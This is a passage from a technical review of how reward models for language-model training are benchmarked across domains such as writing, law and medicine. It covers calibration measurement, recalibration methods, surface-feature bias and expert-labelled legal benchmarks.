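The model in the last row can give only whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and the benchmark counts ties as errors, so a model that gave every answer a 7 would score 0%. The writing result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model preferred the wrong style two times out of three. Part of the gap between scalar and generative models comes from this scoring method.

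Generative models can also be less stable. When the benchmark rephrased a request twice without changing its meaning, Skywork V2 ranked the four answers identically in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for the much larger Qwen3-235B.

The safety slice contains only harmless prompts, such as questions that merely sound dangerous, and excludes refusals. A score of 73% on it therefore doesn't show whether a reward model recognises a harmful answer. RewardBench 2's safety slice tests almost the opposite, since the right answer is to decline, and the best models score about 97%. It would make no sense to average the two safety scores or use one to check the other.

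### Forty-nine scenarios

Narrower categories might reveal weaknesses that broad ones hide. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios, with most prompts taken from WildChat. GPT-4 rated answers from 14 language models on a five-point scale, and the test items are pairs of answers with different ratings. The benchmark has more than 18,000 pairs, an average of several hundred per scenario.

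The top reward models were fairly consistent across helpfulness tasks, though Llama 3.1 70B's performance fluctuated on translation. Their performance on harmlessness tasks was much more uneven. Models did well on requests about nonviolent crime and "specialized advice", but all of them were weak on privacy and intellectual property. On scenarios involving sex, some were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than guessing.

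Models that ranked high for helpfulness didn't necessarily rank high for harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues ranked the ten best models separately on each and found a correlation of −0.57 between the rankings. With only ten models, this result is suggestive at most, and choosing only top models can itself create a negative correlation.

Scarce feedback alone does not explain the harmlessness results well, because developers set different standards for refusing. For instance, some generative models gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety rules. A model can therefore fail in these scenarios even if it understands the answers.

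The labels are another limitation. GPT-4 supplied them, and in a check on 200 pairs, its choices matched those of human annotators only 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. GPT-4o, a closely related model, ranked first overall, perhaps partly because the two models judge responses similarly. The models tested date from 2024, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

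### Fourteen exam subjects

A benchmark can group its questions by academic subject instead of task type. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained reward models to recognise correct worked answers to multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. They then tested how well the models picked the best of up to 128 answers to a new question.

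The team trained each type of model on one subject alone and on all 14 together, then compared the two versions' best-of-16 results on that subject. The joint training set includes that subject's questions, so the comparison shows what the other 13 subjects add. This is close to the experiment that the preference studies lack.

Scalar models did much worse when trained on only one subject. Training on other subjects evidently helped them, even though each subject then made up a smaller share of the data. Generative models trained on one subject did only slightly worse and sometimes better, probably because they can draw more directly on the language model's existing knowledge.

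This result is reassuring if legal tasks make up only a small share of the data, but exam labels are an easy case because an answer is right or wrong by the same standard in every subject. Preferences may follow standards that conflict between subjects.

The generative models also performed better on separate medical and legal exams. Lee and colleagues recommend the generative model that judges the whole solution, both for mixed domains and for cases with little training data. That model took over 100 times as long per answer as a scalar model, so a developer might still choose the scalar one for a busy service.

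The study also shows why mathematics results are a poor guide to performance in other subjects. In mathematics, scalar models that scored every step of a solution beat those that scored the whole solution, but this advantage disappeared across the 14 subjects. Solutions outside mathematics tended to be longer, which gave the step-by-step models more chances to reject a good one by mistake. Their step labels also came from a language model instead of people, and tests with artificial errors showed that these models are very sensitive to noisy labels.

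### Writing, where feedback is plentiful

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that four scalar reward models averaged only 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench, a test of creative quality. Writing is among the most common uses of chatbots, so this result suggests that scarce feedback is not the main cause of low scores in weak domains.

The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote texts in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. The team removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, so reward models could no longer score well by spotting mistakes. Eleven trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3 for qualities such as originality and style. The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the ratings were at least a point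 apart and the lengths weren't too different.

Scores varied among the four models. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on the English pairs, with a margin of about ±3 points, so it clearly did better than guessing. AceMath-7B is a mathematics model, poorly suited to judging poems. Its English scores are identical to those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. Leaving AceMath-7B out raises the average only to 53.6%, so the general conclusion still holds.

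Ying and colleagues attribute the failure to the scalar design, because generative reward models that reason before judging reached 81.8%. Only one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored that high, on the English pairs. The other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%, and all three average about 65% across both languages. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), another reasoning model, RRM-7B, scores just 44.7%, apparently on the Chinese pairs. Clearly, a reward model can write out its reasoning and still judge style poorly.

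Claims about individual genres are weaker still. Ying and colleagues highlight an accuracy range of 18.2% to 81.8%, with both extremes in Chinese poetry. The percentages imply that this genre has about 11 pairs, so one model got 2 right and the other 9. Neither result would be very surprising from a model that was guessing. English poetry and scriptwriting have only about 25 and 23 pairs.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) got much better results by training specifically on stories. The stories came from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where several people respond to the same prompt and readers vote. In each pair, the story with more votes had to lead by at least 25% and have been posted later, so that it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. The team also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won half the time.

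A scalar model trained on 43,827 of these pairs agreed with readers on 78% of 2,480 newer pairs. Without this training, Llama 3.1 8B agreed on 58% when prompted as a judge, and the best such judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73%. A scalar model can evidently learn much about literary preferences. Generative models trained on the same pairs also reached 78%, but training them to reason first lowered this to 72%, which is further evidence against the idea that reward models fall short here because they lack reasoning.

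The filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. When Fein and colleagues trained a small model on 395,000 pairs without controlling for posting time, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that controlled for time but not length, it levelled off at about 70% and usually chose the longer story. The cleaned test set favours training data cleaned in the same way. Even so, a reward model trained on over 20 times as much feedback on stories can still learn to favour length.

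The gap between 78% and 52.7% doesn't fairly measure the benefit of training on stories, because the tests differ. LitBench trains and tests on the preferences of one forum's users, while WritingPreferenceBench uses trained annotators and covers many genres. LitBench also tested no general-purpose scalar reward models on its stories, and the four that WritingPreferenceBench tested may have been trained on little creative writing.

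Who wrote the texts probably also matters. LitBench's stories were written by people, whereas WritingPreferenceBench consists of AI-written texts that had already passed a quality filter. To test whether their model could also predict people's preferences between AI-written stories, Fein and colleagues had it rank 64 of them for each of 40 prompts, then showed people the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked stories. People chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. That difference is small for the top and bottom of a set of 64, and 40 prompts are too few to be confident that it is real.

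*StoryAlign* (2026) also found a large effect of authorship, though with a different kind of judge. An automatic story-scoring method chose correctly in 94% of pairs with two AI stories but in only 54% of pairs with one human and one AI story. The same judge's accuracy on a slice labelled "stories" could therefore be high or close to chance, depending on which pairs the slice contains.

Writing suggests that reward models can be inaccurate even on a common task. The cause may still be a shortage of the right feedback, since the LitBench model improved greatly once it had tens of thousands of clean comparisons between stories. Ordinary writing feedback, which probably includes a lot of editing and translation, may contain plenty of evidence about grammar and length but very little about why one good story is better than another.

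### Skills instead of areas of life

These benchmarks would be of little help to someone choosing a reward model for a benefits advice service. Most of their slices cover skills, such as mathematics, safety or following instructions. Lee and colleagues report on law and health, but choosing the right exam answer is different from judging advice to a tenant facing eviction. The "specialized advice" scenario in *RMB* belongs to the harmlessness half, so it tests whether answers to risky requests are safe, and an answer can be safe but completely unhelpful.

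*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) makes a similar complaint about writing. It argues that broad categories like chat and reasoning can't show whether a reward model detects when an answer meets only some of the user's requirements.

RewardBench 2's factuality slice may well include questions about health or benefits, but they would be few. If health questions made up 5% of its 475 prompts, the share OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, there would be about 24. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be ±16 points, too wide to detect a moderate weakness.

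Tests drawn from chat logs also have the same mix of tasks as the logs. If WildChat users rarely ask about disability benefits, there will be few examples both in the feedback used to train a reward model and in a benchmark built from their prompts. If such questions made up 1% of RewardBench 2's factuality slice, or about five prompts, a model that went from getting them all right to all wrong would lose only one point on the slice. RewardBench 2 gives its six slices equal weight in the final average, which balances the skills tested but doesn't change the mix of subjects within each slice.

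A benchmark could instead sample a fixed number of prompts from every subject that matters to its users. About 250 pairs per subject would reduce the margin of error to ±5 points at 80% accuracy. The labels would have to come from people who can tell, for example, a correct answer about disability benefits from a plausible wrong one, which most annotators and language models may not be able to do.

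## How far reward model confidence can be trusted in each domain

A reward model that is right on only 65% of medical pairs can still be useful if it is about 65% confident on them. A developer can ask doctors to check the uncertain pairs, or give their scores less weight in training. If the model is 95% confident on the same pairs, neither safeguard works. Accuracy is 65% in both cases, so researchers have to measure confidence as well.

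### Measuring calibration on preference pairs

A reward model's confidence on a pair of answers is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring one, so it lies between 50% and 100%. Researchers group pairs with similar confidence to compare confidence with accuracy, because on any single pair the model is either right or wrong.

The expected calibration error is

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all pairs) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

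Here is the calculation for 100 invented pairs.

| Confidence | Pairs | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 40 | 58% | 22 | 55% | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |
| 65–85% | 30 | 75% | 21 | 70% | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |
| 85–100% | 30 | 95% | 24 | 80% | 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 7.2 points, or 0.072 in the notation many papers use. Most of this error comes from the pairs where the reward model is most confident, which a developer would be least likely to check.

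Checks of a reward model's confidence can go wrong because many preference datasets list the preferred answer first. If researchers group pairs by the model's probability that the first answer is better, that answer wins 100% of the time in every group. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting each pair twice, once in the original order and once with the answers and label swapped. Grouping pairs by the model's confidence in the answer it scores higher also works.

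Unlike accuracy, calibration depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but a gap of 1.0 becomes 2.0 and the confidence rises from 73% to 88%. Best-of-N would select the same answers, but reinforcement learning can be more sensitive to this change. *SWE-RM* (2025) analyses a reward model that estimates how likely it is that a software agent's attempt succeeded, and shows that consistently high or low estimates, relative to the true chance of success, bias the training updates.

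Calibration also depends on whose labels researchers use. In LMArena's mathematics pairs with one right and one wrong answer, 74% of votes went to the right answer. A reward model that always picked the right answer with 74% confidence would be perfectly calibrated against those votes but badly underconfident about which answer is correct.

Some papers use "calibrated" in another sense. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer's "calibrated reward" as the share of a reference model's answers to the same prompt that the answer outscores.

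### How pooling hides errors

The earlier example of chat and code showed that overconfidence in one domain can cancel underconfidence in another. This can happen even when the domains differ in size. Suppose a model is 80% confident on every pair in a test set that is three quarters coding and one quarter medicine.

| Domain | Share of pairs | Confidence | Accuracy | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
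| Coding | 75% | 80% | 85% | 5 points too low |
| Medicine | 25% | 80% | 65% | 15 points too high |
| Pooled | 100% | 80% | 80% | none |

The pooled accuracy is 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 65% = 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero.

Errors are harder to notice in rarer domains. If medicine made up 3% of the pairs, the model could be 30 points overconfident on it, and about 0.9 points of underconfidence everywhere else would cancel this out in the overall average. Even with no cancellation, medicine would add only 0.9 points to the expected calibration error (ECE).

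Training on uneven feedback could produce this pattern. If the model couldn't distinguish the two subjects, a uniform confidence of 80% would minimise its loss on this mix. A real reward model can easily distinguish medicine from code and could learn to be less confident on medicine, but this would reduce its training loss only slightly because there are few medical pairs.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) gives the related warning that ECE falls to zero for any model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), doesn't have this flaw. But in the example, correcting the model's confidence in both domains improves the score only from 0.160 to 0.153. Reporting each domain separately makes the problem much easier to see.

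### Calibration on general benchmarks

Published ECEs for reward models are often fairly low. In *RewardUQ*, they mostly stay below 0.10 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. *RewardUQ* calculates ECE separately for four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and then averages the results, so overconfidence in one category can't cancel underconfidence in another. But the paper reports only the averages, and an average of 0.10 could mean an error of 0.40 in one category and zero in the other three.

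In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2, where each item has one good answer and three bad ones. They used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options to convert each item's four scores into the probability that each answer is the best. They then pooled these probabilities across five categories, excluding the Ties category, and sorted them into ten groups to calculate one expected calibration error (ECE) per reward model.

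The better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. Good calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because a model that gave every answer a 25% chance would have an ECE of zero and be no better than guessing.

Thies and colleagues ranked the models by calibration and by accuracy in each category. The two rankings agreed most on focus and safety and least on mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that answers can be more or less on topic or safe, so confidence can rise gradually with quality. In mathematics or tasks with an exact rule, one small slip can ruin an answer, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

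The correlations may also have a simpler explanation. Focus and safety supply about 54% of the items in the pooled ECE, while mathematics and precise instructions supply only 19%, so a model's overall calibration would naturally be more closely related to its performance on focus and safety. The smaller categories also give noisier accuracy scores. Under either explanation, the correlations don't show that reward models are overconfident in mathematics. Showing that would require an ECE for mathematics alone.

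Other results suggest that accuracy and calibration usually, but not always, improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 81.0% and 90.9%, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2%, respectively. However, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found that Bradley-Terry training on simple winner-and-loser labels tended to worsen calibration even as accuracy rose moderately. These labels record a narrow majority among annotators the same way as a unanimous verdict. When the training labels recorded how divided the annotators were, the score gaps became smaller.

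### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

If scarce feedback causes overconfidence, a reward model's calibration should get worse on material unlike its training data. An early test found that this depends on whether the prompt or the answer is unfamiliar. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a small reward model trained to judge English summaries by translating the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

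| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar prompts slightly improved calibration, while unfamiliar answers made it clearly worse.

The team then inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the answers. When they damaged the answers slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they damaged the answers heavily, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original answers. But the heavily damaged answers were close to nonsense, so the original human preferences may no longer have applied.

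A plausible but wrong legal answer seems closer to the slightly damaged case in LeVine and colleagues' experiment, because it is in fluent English and resembles the answers the reward model was trained on. If so, we would expect reward models to be overconfident in law. This prediction goes beyond the experiment, which tested one small model on summaries and left changes of subject for future work.

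### Reliance on surface features

A reward model's confidence can also be misplaced because the model responds to how an answer looks. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

The researchers used about 100 questions per feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions in each comparison had been rewritten, so ideally they differed only in the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label.

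Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, chose the longer version 60% of the time on average, compared with 34% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this rate "miscalibration", but it measures accuracy on pairs designed to be misleading rather than expected calibration error (ECE), because it counts a wrong choice made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%.

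The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer was formatted as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. The models seem to have greatly amplified modest patterns in the data.

To counteract this, the team took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell by 6.9 points, to 32.5%, while their RewardBench scores hardly changed.

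The average combines very different results. Disagreement fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The changes for the other three features were small enough to be due to chance, including increases of about 4 or 5 points for lists and sycophancy. The same kind of GPT-4o rewriting produced both the training and the test pairs, so part of the gain may come from the reward model recognising the style of those rewrites. The method could also make the reward model less accurate in medicine or law, where a technical term is sometimes the right word.

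Surface features could matter more in domains the reward model knows little about. Suppose the gap between two answers' scores is the sum of a content part, which favours the better answer, and a style part, which favours the more polished one. Suppose also that the style part is 0.8 in both coding and law, while the content part is 2.0 in coding but only 0.3 in law.

| Domain | Better answer is more polished | Better answer is less polished |
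|---|---|---|
| Coding | right, 94% confident | right, 77% confident |
| Law | right, 75% confident | wrong, 62% confident |

If both cases are equally common, the model is right on half the legal pairs with an average confidence of 69%. This is lower than its confidence in coding, but still 19 points too high. The style part is the same in both domains, but the content part is so weak in law that style decides the outcome.

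*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* doesn't test this hypothesis. Disagreement was among the highest for vagueness, but vagueness was tested on specialist questions about language-processing research and the other features on different questions, so the effects of feature and subject can't be separated. A proper test would apply the same five rewrites to coding, medical and legal questions and have experts judge the pairs.

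### The missing measurements in medicine and law

No one appears to have published a measurement of a reward model's calibration on medical or legal preference pairs. The claim that reward models are overconfident where feedback is scarce is therefore inferred from related evidence, which is mixed.

Language models that answer medical questions tend to be overconfident. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), every model's average confidence in its chosen answer exceeded its accuracy on every benchmark where the study assessed calibration. The gap was 5.8 to 13.6 points for the model Jev and 8.4 to 16.0 for GPT-6 Sol. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol was right only 41.1% of the time when it was 80–90% confident. A reward model built on an overconfident language model might also be overconfident, but comparing two pieces of advice is a different task from choosing an exam answer, and reward training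 changes how the model computes its confidence.

Training a model on more medical data might not make its confidence more reliable. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a general Llama model with a version trained further on medicine. The medical version was less accurate on both tasks tested, and its high-confidence answers were less trustworthy.

A judge model can also be underconfident in unfamiliar domains. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.032 on a familiar robot to 0.148 in unseen domains, where it often underestimated the chance of success. Lowering the model's confidence in every unfamiliar domain would have made this underestimation worse.

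### Recalibrating each domain

A developer can correct a reward model's confidence without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides every score gap by a number T:

confidence = sigmoid(gap ÷ T).

A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled pairs the model hasn't trained on. In the pooled example, a gap of 1.39 corresponds to 80% confidence. A T of 2.2 would lower that confidence to 65% for medicine, and a T of 0.8 would raise it to 85% for coding. A single T fitted to both domains together would be 1, which would leave the confidence at 80% in both.

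Peng and colleagues used RM-Bench's Normal dataset to fit the two numbers a and b in the Platt scaling formula, sigmoid(a × gap + b). For preference pairs, b should normally be zero, because swapping the two answers must turn a probability of 70% into 30%. When b is zero, Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling, with a equal to 1/T.

Neither method improves accuracy. The reward model would still be right on only 65% of the medical pairs, but the developer would know to be careful with its predictions there.

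The labels need to come from the domain itself. Suppose a model gives the same confidence to every pair in a new subject, and its accuracy there could be either 25% or 75%. Without labels, the developer can't tell these cases apart, and any confidence they choose will be at least 25 points off in one of them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this argument to show that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain from unlabelled data alone.

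They also tested how well corrections transfer between domains. In their main experiment, eight small language models estimated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarisation. None of these domains was specifically medical or legal.

| Correction | Source of labels | ECE afterwards | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.393 | – |
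| Platt scaling | one other domain | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | one other domain | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | all seven other domains | 0.271 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labels from the domain | 0.257 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 labels from the domain | 0.254 | 9% |

Calibrating with 16 labels from the target domain gave the best results, although the expected calibration error (ECE) was still large at 0.254. Each test had only 24 items, which tends to inflate ECE. Corrections from other domains were riskier for judges that started out better calibrated. With four larger models, Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened the Brier score in 55% of cases.

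The difference in a reward model's accuracy between two domains poorly predicted whether a confidence correction fitted in one would work in the other. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, or 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Neither is clearly different from zero. Lower accuracy in medicine than in coding is therefore only weak evidence that a reward model's confidence is unreliable in medicine.

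A developer needs more labelled pairs to correct a small error than a large one. With 16 medical pairs and a true accuracy of 65%, the margin of error is about ±23 points, so the developer could easily miss the 15-point overconfidence in the example or overcorrect it. With 200 pairs the margin is about ±7 points, and with 1,000 it is about ±3. Sixteen labels helped in the experiment because the judges' original errors were large.

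*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) also found that corrections helped most where the initial error was large. One model's accuracy on a new collection of X-rays differed by 37 points from its accuracy on the original collection. With 200 local labels, the best method reached a calibration error of 0.078, compared with 0.366 for a simple constant estimate. For another model, with a gap of about 11 points, the constant estimate already had an error of 0.113, and one of the more elaborate methods raised it to 0.224.

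Proving that a correction has failed takes far more data than improving it. Afrin and Shihab's test raises an alarm only when the calibration error is almost certainly above a chosen limit. Even with 1,024 labels from the new domain, it detected only 13% of the harmful cases.

Recalibration can also worsen decisions that depend on a fixed threshold. In the same study, a system accepted answers with at least 50% confidence and received a penalty for errors and for abstaining. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below the threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73. A developer who recalibrates a reward model should therefore choose the threshold again, using labels from the same domain.

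The developer in the earlier worked example had only 200 legal pairs. Setting all of them aside for calibration would leave none for training, so the developer would probably have to buy new labels to recalibrate the model on legal tasks. Lawyers would have to supply these labels, because calibrating to ordinary users' votes would make the model's confidence match how often it agrees with those users, even where they are wrong about the law.

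## Expert-labelled tests in medicine, law, civic information and everyday advice

A reward model may score badly on law only because the test's labellers don't know the law. Some tests in law and medicine reduce this problem by using expert labels. But these tests tend to cover professional tasks, such as drafting an indictment or reading a scan, and include few of the questions people typically ask a chatbot.

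### Building a legal benchmark

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks, mostly in Chinese law. The tasks fall into five levels: knowledge (such as reciting a statute), understanding (extracting a timeline from case documents), analysis (weighing evidence), decision (predicting a sentence) and writing (drafting an indictment).

About 30 language models supplied the candidate answers. Annotators with legal training used a reference answer to write a rubric for each task, and the answers were then scored automatically. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the scorer for most tasks, but simple rules were enough for some. For example, a predicted prison sentence lost one point out of 100 for each month it differed from the real one. The team then paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10%, and five master's students in law checked the pairs.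 A pair stayed in the benchmark only if the student preferred the same answer as the scorer.

The checking took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each pair kept, which helps to explain why expert feedback is scarce. The filtering removes close calls, so the benchmark is probably easier than the comparisons a reward model would make in use.

In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, two annotators agreed 79% of the time, or 84% when ties are excluded. If they make mistakes independently and equally often, 84% agreement means each is right about 91% of the time (0.91² + 0.09² ≈ 0.84). If 9% of the benchmark's labels were wrong at random, a reward model with a measured accuracy of 78% would really be right on about 84% of the pairs, so wrong labels would explain only 6 points of its 22% measured error rate. The true share of wrong labels should be lower than 9%, because every label also had to match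 the automatic score.

### Results by task level

General-purpose language models, which Huang and colleagues simply prompted to compare two answers, took the top places, led by Claude Opus 4.7 with 86.9%. The best of the six scalar reward models scored 78.1%, and the others scored between 63% and 71%. The table also includes LegalOne-8B, a language model specialised in law that the team prompted as a judge.

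| Model | Overall | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% | 81.4% | 87.0% | 87.5% | 82.7% |
| Skywork V2 on Qwen3-8B | 78.1% | 77.1% | 70.6% | 84.1% | 79.7% | 72.6% |
| LegalOne-8B | 74.7% | 83.5% | 65.8% | 80.1% | 73.8% | 54.8% |
| Skywork V2 on Llama 3.1 8B | 70.9% | 68.3% | 64.9% | 75.6% | 75.0% | 63.7% |

The best scalar model is within 3 points of Claude on analysis but almost 15 points behind on knowledge. This may be because it scores well-argued answers higher but often fails to separate answers that quote the right statute from those that quote the wrong one.

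Analysis was also the level on which the annotators agreed least in the blind check (65%), and writing the one on which they agreed most (96%). The scalar models did much better on analysis than on writing. The agreement figures come from few pairs, and for writing tasks the annotators could read the automatic scorer's reasoning, which may have led them to the same verdict. Still, these results don't support the idea that reward models are weakest wherever people find it hard to judge.

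### One series of reward models on two bases

The two Skywork V2 models in the table are about the same size, but the one built on Qwen3-8B scores 7.3 points higher. With 1,331 pairs, that gap is too large to be chance. The difference in base model is the obvious explanation if both learned from the same preference data, but Huang and colleagues don't specify whether they did.

Comparable models without this reward training show a similar gap. When prompted as judges, Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.4%, a difference of 8.3 points. Qwen's advantage therefore probably predates the Skywork training, which changed it little.

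Qwen is a Chinese family of models and the benchmark is in Chinese, so its advantage may reflect skill in Chinese rather than in law. Legal specialisation gave mixed results. LegalOne-8B scored 7 points higher than the prompted Qwen3-8B on knowledge but 16 points lower on writing.

General preference training seems to help with legal answers. The smallest Skywork V2 model tested, built on Llama 3.2 3B, scored 71.4%, compared with 56.2% for a prompted Llama of the same size. The gains for the two 8-billion-parameter models were only 2 to 4 points. These differences aren't due purely to the training, because scalar models and prompted judges evaluate answers differently.

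### Giving the judge the answer

If a model misjudges legal answers because it lacks legal knowledge, a reference answer should help. Huang and colleagues tested this by showing five general-purpose models the reference answer along with the two candidate answers. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 86.9% to 91.8%, and Qwen3-14B's from 77.8% to 86.1%. Qwen3-14B gained 14 points on knowledge and 12 on understanding, but less than 3 on either analysis or writing. Two of the five models got worse at judging writing with the reference answer.

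This gain is fairly direct evidence that missing knowledge causes some of the errors, since none of the models received further training. Its size calls for some caution, because the rubrics behind the labels also drew on the reference answers. A judge given the reference is better informed about the law, but it also sees material that helped shape the labels.

Asking the models to write their own rubric before judging was less useful. Four of the five scores changed by about one point at most, and Kimi K2.5's score fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. The team suspects that these rubrics were too generic, with criteria such as clarity and completeness that could apply to any legal question.

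### Training on 39,000 legal pairs

Legal preference pairs should make up for a shortage of legal feedback. Huang and colleagues built about 39,000 pairs, 33,000 from judicial exams and 6,000 from an existing legal dataset. Two language models wrote a total of six answers to each question, GPT-5.2 scored them against a reference answer, and the team paired the best answer with the worst. They then trained scalar and generative reward models on these pairs, starting from two base models.

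| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Prompted, with reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Scalar, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Scalar, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Generative, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |

The gains from training were inconsistent. Qwen3-8B scored lower after scalar training on all the legal pairs than when it was prompted without training. It also scored 5 points below Skywork V2, which has the same base but wasn't trained specifically for law. On Qwen2.5-7B, scalar training added about 7 points. The two scalar models trained on 39,000 pairs scored almost the same, although their bases had started 10 points apart, so the training data seems to have limited their scores. Giving Qwen3-8B a reference answer helped more than any of the training.

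These results weaken the view that law only needs more feedback, but they don't show that legal feedback is useless, because the training pairs were a poor match for the test. Exam questions supplied about 85% of the training pairs but only 54 of the 1,331 test pairs (4%). The test has many more pairs about extracting information from case files and drafting documents. The best and worst of six answers may also differ so obviously that training on them does little to help a model judge answers closer in quality.

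Judges that were more accurate on the benchmark were also better at selecting answers. In a small experiment, ten judges each picked the best of four answers that Qwen3-4B gave to each question from two other Chinese legal tests. The judges ranked in almost the same order as on the benchmark, with a correlation of 0.98. Taking the first answer every time gave an average score of 51.0, compared with 52.4 when the best scalar model selected the answers and 54.3 when Claude Opus 4.5 did. An older Skywork model, which had scored 67.0% on the benchmark, achieved 50.9.

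### Knowing when to abstain

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) presents a different benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench, that covers criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Experts wrote its 100 questions and reference answers, but a language model labelled the 1,220 pairs of responses.

Each question comes with ten passages from a legal manual. In half of the versions, the team removed the passage containing the answer, so the better response is to say the evidence is insufficient. As a result, 78% of the pairs depend on whether the model should answer at all, and only 56 pairs depend on whether its legal conclusion is correct.

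A high score therefore mostly reflects good judgment about when to abstain. That judgment matters for legal advice, and general reward models can be very bad at it. In a separate test using non-legal questions paired with passages, an early Skywork reward model preferred the abstention only 2% of the time when the passages didn't contain the answer.

Franzone and colleagues trained several language models with DPO and used the average log-probability of a response's words as its reward. The table shows how accurately Ministral-8B judged the Australian pairs after training on different data.

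| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| 1,600 general | 67.6% |
| 940 legal | 61.9% |
| General and legal | 66.0% |
| Legal, with lengths balanced | 81.8% |
| General, and legal with lengths balanced | 84.9% |

The general, non-legal pairs helped more than the original legal ones. The team then rewrote some of the responses so that the two in each pair were closer in length, and accuracy after legal training rose by 20 points with no new legal questions. In the original pairs, abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and substantive answers about 100, so the difference in length had probably made it harder for the model to learn the lesson about evidence. The test pairs seem to have been rewritten in the same way, so part of the gain may come from recognising the style of the rewritten responses.

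### Do AI judges agree with lawyers?

Franzone and colleagues found that 92% of the preferences in the Australian data stayed the same when three other language models relabelled it. Lawyers could still disagree with the preferences that the models agreed on.

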